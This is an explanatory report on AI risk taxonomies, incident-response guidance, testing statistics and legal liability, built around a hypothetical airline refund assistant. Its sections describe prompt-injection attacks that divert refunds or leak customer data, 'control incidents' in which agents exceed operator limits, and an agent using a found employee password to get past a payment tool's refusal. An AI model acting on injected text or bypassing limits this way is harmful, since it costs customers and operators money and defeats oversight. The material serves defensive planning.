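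The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organized around the outcomes that a security department should achieve under NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, whereas the other lists sort flaws or attacks. It applies these outcomes to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The refund assistant falls mainly in the first. The profile's tables give every outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

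With this arrangement, the malicious e-mail falls under several headings. Limiting the payment tool is protection, noticing an unusual card is detection, and deleting the e-mail and any note made from it is response. The advantage is that a security department that already works this way can add AI to its existing plan, but somebody has to know about prompt injection first to see which outcomes it affects. The December 2025 version was only a preliminary draft, meant to collect comments before a fuller one.

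### How little the published lists have in common

Researchers at MIT have tried to combine the many lists of AI risks in one database, the AI Risk Repository. They searched the literature for published taxonomies, asked experts for more, and copied each risk in its original wording. They then classified every risk by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system brought about the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains divided into 23 subdomains.

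The first version, from August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, and the researchers have added to it since. On average, a taxonomy in that version covered 34% of the subdomains, or about eight of the 23, and the most comprehensive covered about 70%. If two taxonomies each covered eight subdomains chosen at random, they would share fewer than three on average. Authors don't choose at random, so the overlap between two taxonomies on the same subject is probably higher.

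Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. A taxonomy of privacy risks should leave out weapons and energy use, and Vassilev and colleagues leave out inaccuracy on purpose. The figures are a better reason to use several lists than to reject any one of them. A travel company that used only a security taxonomy would have no entry for invented policies, and one that used only NIST's twelve headings could easily overlook sycophancy.

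When lists are combined, the same failure can appear under several names. "Confabulation", "misinformation" and "hallucination" overlap but are not identical, so somebody at the company has to decide whether three entries are one risk. The repository's two classifications help with that decision. However, the repository catalogues what people have written about, so the number of entries on a risk reflects how often authors mention it rather than how often it happens.

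### When an agent's act counts as instructed

A taxonomy can also determine which procedure a company follows after an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents don't act as intended. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

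In a footnote, the agencies apply this to prompt injection. When an agent acts on an injected instruction, they count the act as instructed and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. So if a stranger's e-mail makes the refund assistant send $200 to his card, the payment is instructed, even though the travel company forbade it. The same payment would be uninstructed if nobody had asked the assistant to make it. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of what a control incident might involve.

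The closest thing to a stated reason is a comparison with ordinary security incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. According to National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

The distinction is useful for choosing repairs. After an injection, the company has to find and delete the planted text and restrict what the payment tool accepts. If an agent exceeded its limits unprompted, other copies of the model may do the same, and the cause may lie in its training. According to National Law Review, the practices therefore include investigating similar agents and ensuring that recovery during training doesn't reinforce the behaviour. Most of that work would be unnecessary if the cause was one malicious e-mail.

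Prompt injection still has a category despite the exclusion. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unlawful threats to the integrity or confidentiality of information, as well as violations of law and security policies, so a diverted refund should qualify. An ordinary mistake is harder to classify. If the assistant invents a 90-day refund right and pays out $200, there is no attacker, and the payment is probably too small to count as a control incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which might cover such a mistake.

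### The objection about deployers and victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the guidance leaves out the companies that deploy agents and the victims of agents that go wrong. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest, but is largely right about deployers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA describes the guidance as particularly for agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, or for other high-risk systems that are not public. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers of such agents. A travel company that buys an assistant from a vendor is not the intended reader, and the definition excludes the attack that such a company has most reason to fear.

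The objection is weaker for victims. Under the practices, organisations should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, share timelines and transcripts with the people responding, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But these steps are voluntary, and a victim who is notified still needs separate guidance on what to do next.

### Sorting a doubtful case

Suppose the refund assistant receives an e-mail about a booking that reads "Please send the refund to my new card, the old one has expired." Company policy allows refunds only to the original card, but the assistant pays the new one. If a thief wrote the e-mail, the payment was instructed, because an adversarial source directed it. If the customer wrote it in good faith, the payment was uninstructed under the agencies' wording, because she is neither the operator nor an adversary. The model made the same mistake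 on the same words in both cases, so the classification depends on the sender's motive, which the company may not learn for days.

Two other cases are also hard to classify. In the first, an attacker's e-mail contains a forged payment-system record, and the assistant may make a payment because of it, even though nobody told it to act on the record. The agencies would probably treat this like a prompt injection, but their wording doesn't make that clear. In the second, the payment tool rejects a thief's refund request, and the assistant might find an employee's password in an old message and use it to issue the refund. The thief asked for the refund but not for the use of the password, so the same event includes both an instructed and an uninstructed act.

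Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic-language report, summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust that makes a related complaint. According to the article, investigators seldom know an agent's intent during an incident, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, so they should first ask whose credentials it used. This advice suits BeyondTrust's business, which is selling identity security, but it is sensible. The travel company, for example, should cut off the payment tool before discussing how to categorise the incident.

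Afterwards, it can test the cause by running the case again with and without the suspicious text. A single rerun proves little, because the model may answer differently each time. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong card in 18 of 50 runs with the e-mail and in none of 50 without it. Then the e-mail is almost certainly the cause, although the error rate without it could still be as high as about 6%. If the assistant pays the wrong card in 18 runs both with and without the e-mail, the e-mail made no visible difference and something else is the cause. If it does so in 18 runs with the e-mail and six without, the e-mail triples the error rate, but the assistant also fails without it. The agencies' definition refers to a primary cause but does not explain how to choose one in such a case.

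None of this works unless the company has saved the model version and everything in the context window. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that ordinary monitoring of networks and log-ins may not capture prompt injection at all.

Whether an act is labelled instructed or uninstructed may eventually decide who pays for the damage. National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. A model developer would then usually prefer to call an act instructed, because the deployer let the e-mail in, while the deployer would prefer to call it uninstructed and blame the model.

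## How organisations test, monitor and answer for these systems

No framework or list gives the travel company a pass mark for its refund assistant, so the company has to choose one and keep evidence that the assistant met it. Employees need the evidence to decide whether to release the assistant. The company may need it again if a customer sues, because a court will probably ask what care it took. It might divide the work like this:

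| Step | Who does it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which risks apply | Customer service manager, with security and legal staff | A dated list of risks, with reasons for those ruled out |
| Write test cases | Employees who know the fare rules | Questions, agreed answers and the policy clause behind each |
| Attack the assistant | Testers who did not build it | Every attempt, including the failures |
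| Set a threshold and decide on release | A named executive | The threshold, the reasons for it, the results and a signature |
| Limit refunds and data access | Payment and database engineers | The settings, and a record of forbidden requests that the software refused |
| Log conversations and actions | IT department | Enough to reconstruct any one case |
| Retest after each vendor update | The people who wrote the test cases | Results for the old and new versions on the same cases |

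### Deciding which risks apply

Lists of AI risks define hallucination and benchmarks measure it, but neither establishes whether it matters for a particular job. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) try to address this by starting with what the model will be used for. Hallucination matters a great deal when a model summarises search results, and perhaps not at all when it suggests ideas for a story.

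They then look for risks in six places: the broad field (such as hiring), the specific problem, the context, the data, the model and the prompt. Because people join and leave a project, they match each risk with a stage at which somebody can assess it and a role with the knowledge to do so. For the refund assistant, a payment engineer can test before launch whether the payment tool accepts a stranger's card, but nobody at the travel company can find out what was in the model's training data.

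The researchers also want companies to reuse their assessments when a model is given a new job, because the model's own risks stay with it. That works for some risks, such as a memorised telephone number, which stays in the model whatever the job. But the rate at which the model misstates a policy depends on the documents and the questions, so the company has to measure it again.

They also suggest that prompt attacks matter less when an organisation uses a model internally and controls its use. EchoLeak is a counterexample. Copilot served a company's own employees, but the attack arrived in an outsider's e-mail, so it is safer to judge the risk by whose text the model reads than by who uses it.

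Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, separate "embedded" risks, which come with the vendor's model, from "enacted" risks, which come from a company's own choices. A company can manage embedded risks only by choosing its vendor carefully, testing the model and negotiating notice of changes. It can change its own choices directly, for instance by removing a tool's permission. The paper recommends an inventory of every generative AI tool in use, listing the model behind it, the data it can reach, its permissions, the points where a person must review its work, and the person who answers for it.

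Such an inventory goes out of date through what they call autonomy creep. The refund assistant might get permission to change bookings in March and to read loyalty accounts in June, each for a good reason, without anyone assessing the two together. The Grok wallet theft began similarly, with a gift that unlocked new tools. The company should review its list of risks whenever a permission changes, as well as once a year.

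### Writing tests from the company's own policies

Suppose one policy page allows a bereavement discount only if the customer asks before travelling. An employee can turn that rule into several test cases:

- A customer asks before the trip.
- A customer asks after the trip, when the right answer is no.
- A customer asks between the outward and return flights, which the page may not cover. The right answer is then to pass the question to a person.
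- A customer asks after the trip and insists that somebody on the telephone promised the discount.

The third case often turns out to be a fault in the policy, which the company can fix before any customer runs into it.

The company needs two collections of test cases. A random sample of last month's real e-mails gives an estimate of how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. Real e-mails are better than invented ones here because employees tend to write clearer questions than upset customers do. A collection of difficult and expensive cases finds more faults per hour of work, but its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because employees chose the cases for being hard.

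Testers who attack the assistant should send it e-mails with planted text, ask for other customers' details, argue with correct answers, and change their approach when something fails. Engineers can check the payment limits separately, and with much less effort, by bypassing the model and sending the payment software a request with a stranger's card number. Ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request each time, so one refusal by the payment software is much stronger evidence that a limit works than one refusal by the model.

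### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions and the graders find no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is smaller still. Statisticians call the rate at which the chance falls to 5% the 95% upper bound. For n tests without a failure,

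(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If none of 300 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations, the number this assistant handles in two months.

Each mistake raises the bound, to about 1.6% with one mistake in 300 tests and about 2.1% with two. After one mistake, the company would need about 474 tests in total, with no further mistakes, to bring the bound back to 1%.

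A rule that requires a clean result also often fails good assistants. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes a 300-question test only 22% of the time. A company whose assistant fails will naturally adjust something and try again with new questions. But if the adjustments don't help and the true rate stays at 1%, the chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts is about 40%. The company should therefore record every attempt, and anyone reading a vendor's clean result should ask how many attempts the vendor made.

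The tests may also be less independent than they look. If an employee writes 30 questions and rewords each of them ten ways, the ten versions may all pass or fail together. The company then has the evidence of 30 tests, and the upper bound is 9.5%. In less extreme cases, a rough guide is

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests are worth about 55.

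An average can hide a bad result on a rare subject. If 2% of e-mails are about bereavement fares, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six answers are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that subject is 39%, so the company should test it separately if mistakes there are expensive.

This arithmetic works only if future cases resemble the tested ones, so it does not apply to attackers, who look for cases that differ. If the assistant resists 300 known malicious e-mails, the company still knows little about how it will handle new ones, as CAISI's tests showed.

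### A second model as judge

An employee needs 150 hours to grade 3,000 answers at three minutes each. A company can instead give a second model each question, its answer and the relevant policy clause, and have it mark the answer right or wrong. The second model costs little to run and does not get tired, but its grading mistakes make the test results less accurate.

In Google's comparison with human raters, GPT-5 caught about 68% of the faulty long answers and wrongly failed about 27% of the sound ones. If the company knows a judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

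true error rate = (share the judge fails − false alarm rate) / (share of errors it catches − false alarm rate)

The corrected error rate is about 6.5% if this judge fails 30% of the refund assistant's answers, but about 1.5% if it fails 28%. Because a two-point difference in the judge's failure rate changes the estimate by five points, the company could not use a judge this inaccurate to check a 1% threshold.

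The judge is more useful for deciding which answers people should read. Suppose it passes 2,700 of 3,000 answers and fails 300, and employees then grade a random 100 from each group. They find 20 real mistakes among the failed answers and one among those that passed. The estimated total is 300 × 20% + 2,700 × 1%, or 87 mistakes, for an error rate of 2.9%. Nearly a third of those mistakes are among the answers that passed. That part of the estimate is also less certain, because one mistake in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, or about 126 mistakes. The employees should therefore spend most of their remaining time on the answers that passed.

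In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The court found that 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. Similar models may miss the same errors, and a model working from memory cannot reliably confirm that a case exists, but a search of court records can. The travel company should likewise use ordinary code to compare any deadline or amount in a reply with its own table of rules, and keep the AI judge for questions that a lookup cannot settle.

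### The release decision

The threshold depends on money as well as statistics. If a wrong answer costs the company $20 on average, a 1% failure rate over 50,000 monthly conversations costs $10,000 a month, which the company can compare with what the assistant saves. It should also give its staff the same test. If they get 2% of the answers wrong, refusing to release an assistant that gets 1% wrong would leave customers worse off, unless the assistant's mistakes are more serious.

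In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of a threshold as a decision somebody must answer for. For example, they want a written justification for the cutoff at which software flags an answer as unsupported, which trades false alarms against missed errors. A written justification would be useful for the release threshold too, since a team that has missed its target has an obvious motive to move the threshold.

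A company can also limit the harm from a wrong decision. If the assistant handles 5% of 50,000 conversations in its first month and fails in 1% of those it handles, about 25 customers get a bad answer, compared with 500 if it had handled them all. A daily limit on refunds also reduces the harm. If the payment software stops at $2,000 a day and the company needs two days to notice an attack, it loses at most $4,000, whatever the attacker gets the model to do.

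The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body that works with the leading AI developers, lists measures like these as the deployer's responsibility. They include running an agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the permissions it needs, watching for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keeping logs for investigations. Most are ordinary security engineering, so the travel company can do them without understanding how the model works internally.

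### Logs and vendor updates

To explain a refund, an employee needs to know what the model had read as well as what it did. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence:

- the prompt and everything else in the context window;
- the tools the agent could use;
- what it did, in order;
- who had authorised it to act;
- its output, and where that output went;
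- the configuration, including the model version.

The article advises sending these records to the monitoring tools that a security team already uses, because nobody will watch a second screen. However, MeriTalk reports that participants in a 2026 NIST workshop noted a tension between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The refund assistant's log would contain death certificates and passport numbers, so the company needs to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. A customer's request to erase her data would also cover the log.

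When a vendor releases an update, the company should run the old and new versions on the same cases so that it can focus on the answers that changed. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 30. If those results came from two separate samples, they would be weak evidence of a decline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. But if both versions ran on the same cases, and 15 answers went from right to wrong while five went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. That is a good reason to delay the update and read the 15 new failures, which may all concern one rule.

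This comparison depends on the vendor announcing the update and keeping the old version available for a while. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that vendors sometimes change models without adequate notice, so the travel company should put a notice period in the contract. It can also rerun a small set of cases every night to catch unannounced changes.

### How many organisations do this

Published surveys more readily show how many people use these tools than how many check the output. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 report that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. The report is by 8am, which sells software to law firms. Among summer associates surveyed by the news service Law360 Pulse, the share using AI on the job rose from 80% to 96% in a year. Neither result shows how many of these users check the output.

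Most evidence on testing and oversight inside companies comes from interviews. Van der Meulen and colleagues spoke to 62 data and technology executives from 41 organisations in the first half of 2025. Some organisations forbid employees to use generative AI unless they have the expertise to challenge its output, and one executive had begun quarterly meetings with vendors. The researchers don't report how many organisations do either. The executives sat on an advisory board of the researchers' centre at MIT, which member companies fund, so their organisations are probably more careful than most.

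There is even less evidence on whether the practices work. Chaturvedi and colleagues screened 4,512 records, kept 122 studies, and found that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Many papers call for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. Despite its weaknesses, the financial-risk pilot that reported a fall in hallucinations from 14.2% to 3.1% provides the kind of measurement they found scarce.

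### When something goes wrong

NIST's general guidance on responding to security incidents dates from April 2025 and is tied to its Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025). Participants at the May 2026 workshop discussed where such procedures fail for AI systems.

Suppose a planted e-mail makes the refund assistant include other customers' booking details in its replies. Conventional monitoring looks for strange log-ins, malicious files and unusual network traffic. It may miss this attack, which consists of ordinary sentences in a reply, and the organisation may well first learn of it from a customer's complaint.

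The usual next step is to disconnect the affected machine. That may not be enough for an agent, which works through accounts on several services, according to ExecutiveGov's coverage of the workshop. If the company disconnects one server, another copy of the assistant may still have access to the e-mail system and the bookings. The workshop report calls for more work on "authorization-scoped containment", which means removing the agent's permissions rather than disconnecting the machine it runs on. Here, the company would cancel the assistant's passwords and keys for every service it uses.

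In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes responders deciding whether to stop an agent mid-task, return to an earlier model version or isolate the document collection while other systems depend on it. If the refund assistant stops halfway, it may have cancelled a booking without paying the refund. Employees need to know in advance how to finish such cases by hand.

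Investigators then try to reproduce the failure, which is difficult because the model chooses tokens with some randomness. If the planted e-mail works in one run out of 20, an investigator who replays the case 20 times has only a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once, and needs 59 replays to raise that chance to 95%. Each replay also needs the exact text and model version from the log.

Model providers, resellers and cloud companies may hold technical records that the travel company would need as evidence, and may control the repair. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. The company has much more power to negotiate these terms before it signs than after a leak.

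The speakers disagree somewhat about how much has to change. Saul argues that the same planning cycle applies to the new assets. James Perry of CrowdStrike argues that traditional methods were not designed for systems that are short-lived and often keep no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity argues that existing plans are not sufficient but that companies need not start again. All three work for companies that sell security or cloud services. Their positions are closer than they sound, because finding, containing and repairing the problem are still the right steps for the refund assistant, but the company lacks the records and access controls to carry them out.

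NIST plans to update its guidance on attacks against AI systems and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines.

Companies also learn little from each other's failures. In the workshop programme, Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, warns that isolated incidents are weak evidence of how likely a failure is to recur. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University describes a reliance on second-hand accounts and recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board. The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, much as accident investigators do for aircraft, but would have no power to regulate.

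### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt booked, applied within a week and spent three months trying to get the reduced rate.

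In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

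Air Canada also lost because it produced so little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, gave no figure for the bereavement fare, and explained nothing about how its chatbot worked. Rivers accepted the customer's screenshot and the customer's estimate of the fare. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (Two of the sums in the ruling are out by $10 each. On its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

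The legal standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot on bereavement fares, recorded the results and corrected known faults could argue that it had met the standard even if the chatbot still made an error. The ruling does not establish how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada did not show that it had done any.

Nobody established that the chatbot was a language model, though the case is often cited as an example of AI hallucination. The conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the wrong answer into a script. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Rivers's reasoning also applies to the refund assistant, because it didn't depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. A company in British Columbia would now be unwise to rely on the argument that its chatbot is responsible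 for its own statements. A year before the ruling, Air Canada had told Moffatt that it had noted the fault so that it could update the chatbot.

The sum was small because it covered only one customer. If the refund assistant made the same false promise in 1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, and each of those customers relied on it and lost $650, the damages would come to $325,000 a month.

### Invented citations in court

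Lawyers provide the longest public record of losses from false output, because opponents and judges check their citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted some, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge named on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge penalised them partly for defending the citations instead of correcting them.

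The fine did not end the practice. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that writes about legal AI, gives a count of 2,184 for 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 cases that month, but that tracker includes suspected cases, so its count is not comparable with Charlotin's.

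Because the total can only rise, it doesn't show whether the problem is still growing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that American cases are accelerating, with 574 in the first half of 2026 against 526 in the whole of 2025. Yet Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. These reports can both be true if the first quarter was the peak. The latest figures may also rise as people find decisions that the database missed. None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct AI-written text.

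Judges' penalties range from a warning to suspension or a large fine. The trademark case with the three rounds of AI review is near the severe end. After the lawyer repeatedly filed false citations despite warnings, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, but the client still bore much of the loss from the lawyer's briefs.

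UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one set of American court rules now requires filings to include verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Free Law Project builds free tools for checking citations against court records.

Checking that each cited case exists would catch only about half of the errors. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed. Software can search an opinion for a quotation, but a person has to read the opinion to tell whether it supports the argument. The same problem arises when the refund assistant cites a real policy page for a rule that the page doesn't contain.

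### Refunds to clients and gaps in insurance

A company that sells AI-assisted work can also lose some of its fee. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to return part of its payment for a government report after a reader found references to nonexistent publications. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model. The repayment is a useful precedent for clients because a contract can require it in advance. The contract can also require the supplier to declare its use of AI and check every reference before delivery.

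Companies usually insure against losses they cannot prevent, but cover for losses from generative AI has become less certain. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so two companies with the same assistant may have different cover.

The exclusion may matter less to the travel company than it appears. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation. They might not cover a customer's loss of $650 because of a false promise, even without the exclusion. The company should also ask about its professional liability and cyber policies, and put specific cases to the insurer in writing: an invented refund policy, a refund diverted by a planted e-mail, and a passport number sent to the wrong customer. If the insurer won't cover these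 cases, only the limits in the payment software and the database restrict how much the company can lose.
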